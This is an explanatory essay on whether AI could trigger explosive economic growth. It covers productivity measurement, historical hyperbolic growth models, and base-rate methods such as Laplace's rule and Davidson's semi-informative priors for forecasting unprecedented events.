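Firms usually have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, 2021) describes how this distorts productivity statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit, and it assigns five of them to redesign its processes around AI. The redesign is valuable, but statisticians don't count it as output, so measured output falls to 95. When the five return to their old jobs, the redesign has made everyone 10 percent more productive and output rises to 110. Measured productivity has fallen by 5 percent and then risen by almost 16 percent, although the real gain was 10 percent.

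American productivity shows no such dip, but measured growth might have been higher without the uncounted work. This effect is limited, because uncounted investment, whatever its size, lowers measured growth only while it is increasing. To lower measured productivity growth by one percentage point a year, it would have to increase each year by about 1 percent of business output, or very roughly $240 billion.

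Electrification is the usual historical example. Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in the early 1880s. Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) reports that electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and that the surge in manufacturing productivity came only in the 1920s. At first, owners often replaced a central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to each machine. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor and factories could arrange them in the order the work required.

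AI may spread faster than electricity did, because a firm can start using it without rebuilding its premises. But anyone who cites the delay in electrification's gains to explain today's weak figures can't easily also expect the double-digit growth Musk predicts by June 2027. A delay also doesn't show that the eventual gain will be large, because a technology that never raises productivity looks the same in its first few years.

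### What GDP leaves out

Measured growth also depends on prices, which are hard to track when products keep changing. Suppose spending on software rises by 5 percent. If statisticians estimate that prices rose by 2 percent, real output grew by 2.9 percent. If they estimate that prices fell by 2 percent, it grew by 7.1 percent. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) reports that software led the upward revision to investment in the latest GDP figures, mainly because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had revised its software prices. The revision raised real GDP growth by 0.9 points but growth before adjusting for inflation by only 0.6 points, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, so lower measured prices account for roughly a third of the increase in real growth.

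Free and very cheap services cause a larger problem. If someone stops paying a lawyer $200 for a simple contract and gets an equally good one from a chatbot they already use, spending falls by $200. Unless statisticians treat this as a fall in the price of contracts, real GDP falls too, although the customer is better off.

Nordhaus partly answered the concern that mismeasurement hides productivity gains, arguing that it hides them only in what consumers buy. When businesses use an improved product to make something else, the gain should appear as higher productivity in their own industries, and he found no broad increase outside information technology in data up to 2014. This answer is weaker where the final output is hard to measure, as in health care. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' productivity figures also exclude government, nonprofit organisations and households, so they wouldn't capture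 better teaching in public schools.

Free services would have to be very valuable to hide an acceleration in growth. One missing percentage point of growth is worth about $2,400 per American household, and the uncounted benefit would have to increase by that much every year. Such unmeasured gains could mean that living standards are rising faster than GDP. More importantly for the reinvestment loop, benefits that users receive for free don't provide money to buy more chips.

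### Readings that would tell a delay from no effect

National productivity figures can test only the larger forecasts within a reasonable time. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* converts several forecasts to annual contributions to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, including three scenarios by Anton Korinek and colleagues that Anthropic published. The last column below shows how many years AI's contribution would have to last before average growth exceeded its trend by two standard errors, which is *n* = (2 / contribution)², with the contribution in percentage points. This assumes that annual productivity growth varies around a known trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, independently from year to year.

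| Forecast | AI's contribution per year | Years needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | About 800 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.12 points | About 280 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 points | 15 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | 9 |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 points | 1 |

The two smallest contributions are also smaller than the 0.2-point revisions that the Bureau of Labor Statistics has just made to productivity growth for both 2024 and 2025. But the extreme scenario would almost double normal productivity growth and should be easy to see by 2028, even if it starts late.

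For smaller effects, comparisons between firms and industries are more useful. If AI's effect is delayed, firms that adopted it early should pull further ahead of similar firms with each year of use, whereas if there is no effect, the gap should stay where it was before adoption. Researchers have to compare trends rather than levels because productive firms are more likely to adopt AI. If the effect is delayed in software, downloads and sales should start to catch up with the additional code. Repeating the survey in 2029 would check the executives' forecast. If four fifths of firms still see no effect, it will be much harder to attribute that to a delay.

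A slowdown in data-centre construction would also help, since it would reduce the spending that now raises GDP. If TFP kept growing faster than before while construction levelled off, the finished data centres would be making the economy more productive. That could still be a one-off gain, like the light bulb's. To count as evidence of a self-sustaining loop, TFP growth would have to keep rising after most firms had adopted AI and investment had stopped rising as a share of output.

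## What long-run economic history shows

Both sides of the dispute cite the history of growth. Sceptics point to the leading economy, where output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Their opponents point to world output over 10,000 years. According to Open Philanthropy, its growth rate took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, but only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If growth kept speeding up like this, it would reach 30 percent a year within a few decades.

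The series for total world output and output per person measure different things, so both can be accurate. Until about 1800, most people lived barely above subsistence, and world output grew mainly because the population grew. Figures for output per person leave out that growth.

### Why hyperbolic growth reaches infinity

In exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same however large the economy becomes. In hyperbolic growth, it rises with the size of the economy. In the simplest case it is proportional to output, *Y*:

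growth rate of *Y* = *c* × *Y*

Output then increases by *c* × *Y*² each year, and solving the equation gives

*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *g*₀ × *t*)

where *Y*₀ is output at the start, *g*₀ is the growth rate at the start and *t* is the number of years since. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero after 1/*g*₀ years, and output becomes infinite. An economy that starts at 2 percent growth gets there in 50 years.

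| Year | Output | Growth rate | Time to next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 25 years |
| 25 | 2 | 4% | 12.5 years |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% | 6.3 years |
| 43.8 | 8 | 16% | 3.1 years |
| 50 | Infinite | Infinite | None |

Output can become infinite in finite time even if the growth rate rises less than proportionally with output. If the growth rate rises in proportion to *Y*^*B* for any *B* above zero, the formula from the earlier software example applies, and output becomes infinite after 1 / (*B* × *g*₀) years. With *B* at 0.5, the economy in the table would take 100 years. With *B* at zero, growth is exponential and output never becomes infinite. *B* is above zero exactly when the loop strength is above one, so historians who estimate *B* are testing whether the past economy had a self-sustaining loop.

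### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, applied an equation of this kind to world population. Animals that compete for food multiply more slowly as they become more crowded. The three electrical engineers suggested that people might do the opposite, because they can communicate and work together against nature. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958:

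population = 179 billion / (years left until 2026.87)^0.99

The decimal date corresponds to Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 percent, and the engineers gave the date a margin of error of 5.5 years.

A little over 8 billion people were alive when the day passed. The formula had predicted about 205 billion for the start of the year. The table compares the formula with population figures from *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993).

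| Decade | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual | Population at end, formula | Population at end, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |

Population growth peaked in 1968 and by the 1980s was well below what the formula predicted. The population itself was still above the prediction because it had grown so fast before. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that it was ahead of schedule even in 1994, halfway to the deadline. Anyone who checked only the population level then would have thought the forecast was on track, a quarter of a century after growth had peaked.

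The margin of error was no protection. It allowed for scatter around the curve, but not for people changing how many children they had.

### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave the curve an economic explanation. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, and everyone can use what others invent, twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. In a poor society, better technology then supports a larger population instead of making people richer.

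Suppose the amount of land is fixed and output is *A* × *p*^(2/3), where *A* is technology and *p* is population. Output per person is then *A* / *p*^(1/3). If population always grows until output per person is back at subsistence, *p* must be proportional to *A*³, so a 1 percent improvement in technology raises population by about 3 percent. Since the growth rate of technology is proportional to population, the growth rate of population is too, which gives the hyperbolic equation.

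Kremer tested the idea that larger populations develop technology faster, using population estimates that go back a million years. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year between 200,000 and 10,000 BCE, by 0.037 percent from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 percent from the year 1 to 1600. Over the whole period, annual growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people. He also compared regions that had no contact with one another before about 1500 and found that those with more land, and therefore more people at the start, developed technology faster. This second test matters because it doesn't depend on how fast the ancient world's total population grew.

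Kremer's fuller model also explains why the acceleration ended. Population takes time to catch up with technology, so when technology improves quickly, people become richer for a while. Once they are rich enough, they have fewer children as their incomes rise, which slows population growth and eventually stops the loop. *1960* (2019), a post on the blog Slate Star Codex, dates the break in the world economy to 1960. Until then, the economy's doubling time had been falling along a nearly straight line that would have reached zero early in this century.

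### Hanson's jumps and Roodman's random histories

The economist Robin Hanson (2000) describes the same history as a series of jumps. In his model, growth is exponential within each of three periods (hunting, farming and industry) and speeds up only when a new way of producing takes over. He calculates that growth became more than a hundred times faster at each jump. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so another hundredfold jump would make it double about every eight weeks. He thought this might happen within a century.

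In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) suggested that the economy might enter a period of faster growth within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years. Even a four-year doubling time means growth of 19 percent a year. The forecast could still prove right, since the 50 years end around 2048, but it extrapolates from only two earlier jumps in the growth rate.

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, returned to a model of continuous acceleration and added randomness. In his model, growth tends to rise with world output, but random disturbances such as plagues and wars have lasting effects on each simulated history. Among simulations that start in 10,000 BCE, one reaches infinite output by 3000 BCE, while others still have not by the year 5000. In simulations that start from actual output in 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047. The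 95 percent confidence range for that median is 16 years either way, and individual simulations can fall outside it.

Under the fitted model, the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10^69. That figure is not believable, and Roodman does not claim it is. His simulations account for random events and uncertainty about the model's parameters, but not for the possibility that the equation itself is wrong. The margin of error from 1960 also left out this possibility.

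Roodman also checked how well the model would have predicted output at each date from earlier data. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations, which suggests that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

This shortfall affects the 2047 date. Roodman estimates *B* at about 0.55. For a smooth curve to reach infinity 28 years after 2019, growth in 2019 would have to be 1 / (0.55 × 28), or 6.5 percent. But world output had doubled since 2000, an average of 3.7 percent a year. With the same *B* and the actual growth rate, the date moves to the late 2060s.

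Roodman gives several reasons not to take infinity literally. Innovations need time to spread, and an equation that fits one range of conditions can fail outside it. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. In his technical paper, he concludes that the good fit is better evidence of an unstable system than of one that is bound to keep rising.

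### Whether the ancient figures show an acceleration

Ben Garfinkel studied premodern data at length and found very little support for hyperbolic growth. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he agrees that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but argues that a single transition explains this at least as well as a trend lasting thousands of years.

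His first objection is that the premodern figures are mostly guesses. He traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The figures for ancient output are no more reliable. DeLong (1998) started from Kremer's population figures and inferred ancient incomes from a relationship between income and population growth that held between about 1850 and 1950. Hanson then used DeLong's series. Because these studies share much of their data, their agreement is only weak confirmation.

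The evidence that population growth accelerated before 1500 is fragile because it depends on the population estimate for the year 1. Kremer's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual growth rises from 0.037 percent before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the population in the year 1 was actually 231 million, growth was the same in both periods. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who defends the hyperbolic reading, accepts that errors of this size are quite possible.

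Garfinkel also estimated *B* from population data up to 1700 and got a range of about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data are compatible with exponential growth. They are also compatible with accelerating growth, because any positive value of *B* would still make growth reach infinity in a finite time. Roodman objected that parts of Garfinkel's analysis tested whether *B* equals one, when the important question is whether it is above zero, and Garfinkel agreed.

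Christiano's main reply is that discarding bad data weakens the case for both readings. A smooth acceleration needs fewer assumptions than several separate periods, each with its own growth rate and starting date. He also points out that growth sped up over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, instead of jumping once. Garfinkel answers that a transition could easily take several centuries. The period also includes the one-off spread of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which helped populations elsewhere grow.

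Statistical tests are unlikely to settle this. When Kremer gave longer periods more weight, he found no break at 1800 in his full data. But the same method found little evidence of a break at 1970, even though population growth had begun to slow by then. Other versions of his tests found breaks at both dates.

Garfinkel's better evidence comes from outside the growth figures. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people and comparable technology, made almost no technological progress. Before the Industrial Revolution, growth came largely from new crops and newly cultivated land, and nearly all energy came from plants and animals. Afterwards, research and fossil fuels became much more important. Kremer's model is consistent with the difference between Britain and China, because he expects institutions to matter more than population in comparisons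 between countries over a short period. The model is less able to explain why so much changed within a few centuries.

A sudden rise in incomes does not by itself prove that the underlying process changed. *Was an Industrial Revolution Inevitable?* (Jones, 1999) presents a single growth model in which living standards barely move for thousands of years and then rise dramatically in less than two centuries. On balance, the historical record shows that growth rates can increase by a large factor, but not that growth had been accelerating steadily before 1500. Using the record to estimate the probability of a future increase requires further assumptions.

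### Whether AI could restart the old loop

If AI restored the link from output to researchers that falling birth rates broke, Open Philanthropy argues, accelerating growth should be the default expectation.

AI would also remove a limit on the old loop, the speed of human reproduction, because factories can make chips much faster than families can raise researchers. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that population could not double in much less than 10 to 20 years without radical changes in fertility. By about 2007, the formula from 1960 required population to double within ten years, so it would have failed even if families had stayed large.

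However, in the old loop, output turned into researchers without any new invention, because people who had enough food had children. The AI loop needs machines that can replace people in both production and research. Ideas may also have become harder to find since the eighteenth century. A high *B* in the past would therefore show that such a loop is possible, but not that AI would produce one as strong.

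Recent growth shows no sign that an acceleration has begun. A reader replying to Christiano's essay *Hyperbolic growth* notes that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while annual growth fell from about 6 percent to 3.5 percent, and takes this as weak evidence that the fastest growth is already in the past. Falling birth rates and the end of rapid catch-up in poorer countries could also cause such a slowdown, and neither would prevent self-reinforcing growth driven by machines.

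A new feedback loop might be hard to see at first. Christiano gives the example of an automated part of the economy that doubles every one or two years. If it doubles every two years and makes up 10 percent of output, it adds about four percentage points to growth. Two years earlier, its share was about half that, so it added only about two points. These figures hold only if the sector keeps its value as its products become cheaper, and according to the bottleneck argument, it would not.

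### Kurzweil's economic forecasts

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who popularised the idea of a technological singularity, made one of the earliest forecasts of this kind that can now be checked. In a 2001 essay, he argued that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 percent a year and that its long-term growth rate would keep rising. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) takes this to mean annual growth of at least 3.5 percent from about 2002. The threshold is clear, but the starting date is FAI's interpretation.

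Between 2002 and 2024, growth exceeded 3.5 percent only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also expected recessions to be shallow and short, but the worst one since the Great Depression came a few years later. He omitted the paragraph containing the growth claim from later reprints.

In 2024, he explained the result by arguing that GDP leaves out most of the value of digital products. He estimated that Americans got more than $1 trillion of benefit from social media in 2019, compared with $36 billion of advertising revenue. But $1 trillion was about 5 percent of American GDP. Even if the estimate is right, spreading that benefit over 15 years would add roughly 0.3 percentage points to annual growth, far too little to raise it from a little over 2 percent to 3.5 percent.

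Computers did improve enormously during those years, but Kurzweil was wrong to assume that GDP growth would follow. Forecasters who infer GDP growth directly from the progress of AI models risk making the same mistake. His record is less relevant to models in which growth accelerates only after machines can do most production and research, because no machine could do that between 2002 and 2024.

FAI also fitted a standard time-series model to quarterly American growth since late 2020 and calculated a range that should contain 99 percent of later quarters if the trend had not changed. Growth at an annual rate of 10 percent, as Musk predicts, would be far outside that range even for one quarter. A quarter at just over 5 percent, the rate that an OpenAI employee known as Roon expects for 2027, would be inside it.

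## Setting a probability for an event with few precedents

Growth has sped up by a large factor in the past, but a forecast also needs a probability. Forecasters usually start with a base rate, which is how often an event has occurred among comparable past cases. Explosive growth in a leading economy has few precedents, and the base rate depends heavily on which cases one treats as comparable.

For example, a forecaster might estimate the probability that, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. The wording follows *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the written terms of the wager that Moll joined. The terms compare each quarter with the best quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count.

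### Which past cases are comparable

A 60-year-old smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of 60-year-olds, the class of smokers and the class of marathon runners. Each class has a different death rate, and the rates don't show which one an insurer should use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A narrower class resembles the person more closely but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only that person.

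The 15 percent event has the same problem. One could compare the next seven years with past years of American history, AI with earlier technologies, or a possible AI boom with rapid growth in poorer countries.

In some of these classes the event has never happened, but its probability can still be above zero. Davidson (2021) points out in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* that otherwise three sunrises in a row would make the next one certain. Open Philanthropy adds that people who ruled out growth beyond the observed range would have been wrong around 1400 and again around 1900.

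### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a way to estimate an event's probability from a record in which the event never happened. His method assumes that the event has the same unknown probability *p* every year. It also assumes a uniform prior, which means that all values of *p* between 0 and 1 are considered equally likely before looking at the record.

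For a given *p*, the chance of *n* years in a row without the event is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Multiplying the prior by this chance, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives

density of *p* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *p*)^*n*

Small values of *p* are now more likely than large ones, and the average value is 1/(*n* + 2). If the event happened in *s* of the *n* years, the average is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is the share of years with the event after adding one year with it and one without.

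To look *m* years ahead, average (1 − *p*)^*m* over the same density. The chance of another *m* years without the event is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), so

probability of at least one event = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

With no event in 150 years, the probability for the next seven is 7/158, or 4.4 percent.

A variant of the billiard-ball example in Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the same answer without calculus. One ball stops at a random point along a table, and another ball does the same each year. The event happens in any year when the new ball stops to the left of the first. After 150 years without the event, the first ball is the leftmost of 151. Seven more years bring the total to 158 balls. Each ball had the same chance of ending up leftmost, so the chance that one of the seven new balls is leftmost, and therefore that the event happens in those seven years, is 7/158.

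The result of Laplace's rule can depend on the unit of time. Davidson calculates that, before any data, the rule gives a 91 percent chance of the event within ten years if each trial lasts a year, 83 percent if it lasts two years, and 99 percent if it lasts a month. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) propose a correction in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*. The unit hardly matters after a record as long as 150 years without the event, and the corrected rule then gives a 7/157, or 4.5 percent, chance of it in the next seven years.

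### The mobilisation years

The United States has grown this fast before. The table combines growth per person, calculated from the Census Bureau's *Selected Per Capita Income and Product Items* (2003), with growth in total output from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Gross Domestic Product*.

| Year | Growth in real GDP per person (2003 figures) | Growth in real GDP (current figures) |
|---|---|---|
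| 1941 | 16.0% | 17.7% |
| 1942 | 17.1% | 18.9% |
| 1943 | 14.9% | 17.0% |

Output per person also reached a new peak in each of these years, so 1941 and 1942 clearly qualify. In the 2003 figures, 1943 falls just short. With the current GDP figures, it would qualify if the population grew by less than 1.75 percent that year, which it probably did. 1943 is even more likely to qualify under the wager's quarterly test. Growth over a calendar year is roughly the average of each quarter's growth from the same quarter a year earlier, so an average of 14.9 percent almost certainly includes a quarter above 15 percent.

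With three events in 150 years, the chance of none in the next seven is

(148 × 149 × 150 × 151) / (155 × 156 × 157 × 158) = 0.83

and the chance of at least one is 17 percent. Excluding 1943 lowers it to 13 percent. But the three years belong to one mobilisation, while the rule assumes independent trials. Counting the war as a single event gives 9 percent.

The probability also depends on the period used. Official data begin in 1929, so half a century of the 150-year record relies on later reconstructions. The official growth rates cover 96 years and include three events, which gives a probability of 25 percent. Starting in 1946 leaves 80 years with no event and gives 8 percent. The same rule applied to the same country therefore produces estimates from 4 to 25 percent.

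### Whether wartime growth says anything about AI

The war years belong in the record if the forecast covers the event from any cause, because an event caused by another mobilisation would count. They have limited relevance to a forecast that covers the event only when AI causes it.

During the Second World War, American industry expanded very quickly when a buyer with almost unlimited funds ordered the goods, which weakens the objection that organisations cannot physically grow so fast. But the economy had much more idle capacity then than it has today. Output per person in 1939 was only 2 percent higher than in 1929.

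The wartime growth also did not sustain itself. From 1940 to 1943, GDP per person rose by 56 percent while consumption per person rose by only 4 percent, because most of the extra output went to the war. GDP per person then fell by 12 percent in 1946 and did not pass its 1944 peak until 1955. A similar surge in AI investment could meet the terms of the wager without any self-reinforcing loop. The war years are therefore better evidence about whether growth can reach the 15 percent threshold than about whether AI will make growth self-reinforcing, which the threshold is supposed to test.

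### Technologies, growth regimes and catch-up economies

AI may be a general-purpose technology, one used throughout the economy, like steam, electricity and computing. None of those three by itself raised growth in the leading economy to 15 percent. With zero occurrences in three cases, Laplace's rule gives the next such technology a 1/5 (20 percent) chance of doing so. A longer list of 20 technologies would lower this to 1/22 (4.5 percent). These are the chances that the technology ever has such an effect. If the effect is equally likely to come at any time in a 40-year period, about as long as electrification took, the chance that it comes within a given seven years is 3.5 percent with the short list and 0.8 percent with the long one.

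Another reference class is changes in the growth regime. One undisputed change, the Industrial Revolution, has occurred since farming began roughly 12,000 years ago. One event in 12,000 years implies a 0.1 percent chance of another in the next seven years.

However, far more happens in a modern year than in an ancient one, so Davidson weights years by how much economic growth they contained. On this measure, the period from 5000 BC to 1956 counts as about 220 years at the pace since 1956. Adding the 70 years since then makes 290, and one event in 290 years gives 4.7 percent. That is still on the high side for the 15 percent event, because the last change in growth regime took generations to raise growth to a few percent.

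Some catch-up economies have grown much faster. Open Philanthropy notes that large economies have reached 10 percent growth, although China never sustained more than that. Setting a base rate would require counting the individual years in which growth per person exceeded 15 percent. If one year in a hundred qualified, the chance of at least one such year in seven would be about 7 percent. But catch-up economies grew quickly by adopting machines and methods that already existed elsewhere. The United States has no richer economy to copy, so AI would have to supply new methods as well as help spread them.

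| Reference class | Events counted | Probability by end of 2033 |
|---|---|---|
| US years, war left out as a special case | 0 in 150 | 4% |
| US years since 1946 | 0 in 80 | 8% |
| US years, war counted once | 1 in 150 | 9% |
| US years, all three war years | 3 in 150 | 17% |
| US years with official data | 3 in 96 | 25% |
| General-purpose technologies, short list | 0 in 3 | 3.5% |
| General-purpose technologies, long list | 0 in 20 | 0.8% |
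| Growth regimes, calendar years | 1 in 12,000 | 0.1% |
| Growth regimes, weighted by growth | 1 in 290 | 5% |
| Catch-up economies | 1 in 100 (assumed) | 7% |

The table is more useful for showing which assumptions lead to a given probability than for calculating an average, which anyone could change by adding another version of a reference class they favour. Base rates alone give a probability above 10 percent only if one treats the Second World War as several precedents or uses a short record. A probability below 1 percent depends on counting centuries in which almost nothing changed, or on comparing AI with a long list of lesser technologies.

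### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's uniform prior is questionable because it gives the event a 50 percent chance in the first year. *Rethinking Laplace's Rule of Succession* objects that the prior treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as no more likely than one between 0.3456 and 0.3457, although many processes rarely succeed. According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, the rule therefore usually overestimates the chance of unprecedented events.

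Davidson replaces the 50 percent with a number based on what people knew beforehand. He applied the method to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person and at no greater cost. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- The start date, before which failure says little about later chances. He mainly uses 1956, when AI research began as a field.
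- The trial, which can be a year, a given percentage increase in research effort, or a given percentage increase in computing power.
- The first-trial probability, 1/*N*, which expresses how hard the problem looked at the outset.
- The weight of the initial belief, which determines how fast failures change it. He usually sets this so that a first-trial probability of 1/*N* means a 50 percent chance of success within *N* − 1 trials.

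After *n* failures, the chance of success within the next *m* trials is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

With *N* = 2, this is Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 at 20 percent. With *N* = 300, Davidson's central choice, the chance of AGI in those 16 years, after 64 years of failure, is 16/379, or 4.2 percent.

He derived the range for *N*, from 100 to 1,000, from four reference classes. Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build suggested a first-trial probability of 1/300 on cautious assumptions and 1/50 on optimistic ones. His list of 11 successes had a median completion time of 75 years, but it leaves out failures. Transformative technologies, of which he counted two, suggested less than 1/130. Technologies now under development suggested a ceiling of about 1/100, since a higher probability would predict an implausible number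 of breakthroughs among them. Solved mathematical conjectures had the best data and suggested 1/170, but he considered them the least relevant because proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

The choice of trial has a large effect, as his estimates for AGI by 2036 show.

| Trial | Low first-trial probability | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
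| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Research effort and computing power were growing fast, so the years to 2036 contained many more trials than the same number of earlier years. The start date matters mainly when the first-trial probability is high. If AGI looked very hard from the start, decades of failure were to be expected and barely change the estimate. Moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the calendar-year estimate from 8.9 to 12 percent if the first-trial probability is 1/100, but leaves it at 1.5 percent if that probability is 1/1,000.

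The same correction lowers the base rate for the 15 percent event. After 150 years without such a year, a first-trial probability of 1/100 gives a 2.7 percent chance of the event by 2033, and 1/1,000 gives a 0.6 percent chance.

The semi-informative priors framework can be used without a clear-cut first trial. Someone who finds a first trial meaningless can instead estimate how many years of work would give an even chance of success, and derive *N* from that estimate. This weakens the objection, made by a reader replying to *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, that the framework is useless because AI research had no such trial.

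A constant chance per trial is also unrealistic, since each year's researchers build on earlier work. Davidson tested models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, though he tried only a few versions. These gave much lower probabilities for the first years, but after a few decades they agreed with his simpler model to within a factor of two.

The more serious limitation, which is deliberate, is that the method takes into account that AGI has not arrived, but not how close it seems. In 2026, calendar-year trials with *N* between 100 and 1,000 give a chance of only 0.7 to 4 percent for AGI by the end of 2033. That is lower than the same method would have given in 2021 for a seven-year period, even though AI has become far more capable since then. Davidson intended his numbers as a prior, the probability assigned before considering specific evidence, and expected people to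 update it.

### Updating two different priors

Bayes' rule is easiest to apply with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the event is coming, divided by its probability if the event isn't. Suppose someone thinks a finding like METR's, that Anthropic's AI progress has roughly doubled in speed, has a 90 percent chance in a world heading for 15 percent growth by 2033 and a 30 percent chance otherwise. The likelihood ratio is 3. Suppose they also think ordinary productivity growth in 2026 has a 60 percent chance in the first world, because adoption takes time, and a 90 percent chance in the second. That ratio is 2/3. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the ratios multiply to give 2.

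The table applies this and other ratios to the 4.4 and 17 percent priors.

| Likelihood ratio | Starting from 4.4% | Starting from 17% |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.5% | 6% |
| 2 | 8% | 29% |
| 10 | 32% | 67% |
| 100 | 82% | 95% |

The person who started with the higher probability always has odds 4.3 times as high as the other's. The gap between their probabilities shrinks much only when the evidence is strong enough to push both close to 100 percent or close to zero. A year of 8 percent productivity growth might do that, but ambiguous results on the research loop cannot.

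The right-hand column contains an error, however. The 17 percent includes the possibility of another wartime mobilisation, and faster AI progress is not evidence of a war. If AI accounts for 4.4 percent and mobilisation for 13 percent, a ratio of 2 should raise only the AI part, to 8 percent. Together, the two give about 20 percent, not 29.

Another common error is counting the same evidence twice. If Claude's work on Anthropic's research largely produced the speed-up METR reports, Claude's rising share of that research adds little evidence for a loop once the speed-up is known. Similarly, someone who chose a high first-trial probability because recent AI models are impressive has already counted those models in the prior and cannot use them again in the update.

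### When the model itself may be wrong

A very small probability often depends on an assumption that deserves less confidence than the number. From 1948 to 2024, American GDP growth averaged about 3 percent a year with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, calculated from U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis figures. If growth followed a bell curve with these values, a year above 15 percent would occur less than once in a million years. When the data start in 1930, growth in the Bureau's *Percent Change From Preceding Period in Real Gross Domestic Product* has a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and a bell curve with that wider spread puts the chance of such a year at about one in 160. GDP grew that fast in three of those 96 years.

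One remedy is to average over models:

probability = sum of (confidence in each model × probability under that model)

Suppose someone is 90 percent confident in the peacetime bell curve and gives the remaining 10 percent to a model in which the event has a 17 percent chance. The overall chance is 1.7 percent, and practically all of it comes from the model they trust less, so calculating the bell curve more precisely would be pointless. The same weighting also lowers high forecasts. If the event is 90 percent likely in a simulation that deserves only 20 percent confidence, and the base rate is 4.4 percent otherwise, the overall chance is about 22 percent.

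Davidson used this method for his final estimate. He gave an initial weight of 30 percent to each of his three kinds of trial and 10 percent to AGI being impossible, then adjusted the weights according to how well each had predicted the lack of AGI so far. This gave an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036, and other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent. He chose the initial weights by intuition, so the average still depends on his judgement, although readers can see where he used it. The average also leaves out models that nobody has thought of.

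### Base rates against causal mechanisms

Forecasters who start from base rates distrust explanations that sound convincing before an event. Kurzweil and the engineers who fitted a curve to world population in 1960 both had a mechanism for faster growth. A forecaster who uses a base rate has to say how unusual the predicted event would be and how much evidence the explanation must provide. Base rates are most useful over a short period, such as seven years, in which an economy is likely to resemble its recent past.

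Those who start from mechanisms reply that counting past cases is useful only when one knows little else. Arbital cites Laplace's calculation, in which 5,000 years of sunrises gave odds of about 1.8 million to one that the Sun would rise again. Anyone who knows how the Sun works has much better grounds for a forecast. By the same argument, 150 years of steady growth show what happens when people do the research and most of the production. If machines took over both, those years would no longer be trials of the same process.

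Knowing the mechanism behind an event can justify discarding the base rate, but only if people understand that mechanism well. Astronomers can usually predict sunrise to within a few minutes, years in advance. Estimates of the AI research loop's strength, however, range from below one to above one, and growth models disagree about what automation would do. Current understanding is enough to justify moving away from the base rate, but not discarding it.

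Forecasters can account for the proposed mechanism without assuming that it works by splitting the forecast into steps. In Epoch AI's model, growth may exceed 20 percent once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. Someone who puts a 10 percent chance on that much automation by 2032, and a 50 percent chance on growth then passing 15 percent before the forecast's deadline, gets 5 percent for this route. That is close to the simplest base rate, but if AI had automated 30 percent of tasks by 2030, this forecaster would raise the probability to about 50 percent, while someone who only counted past years would have no reason to change theirs.

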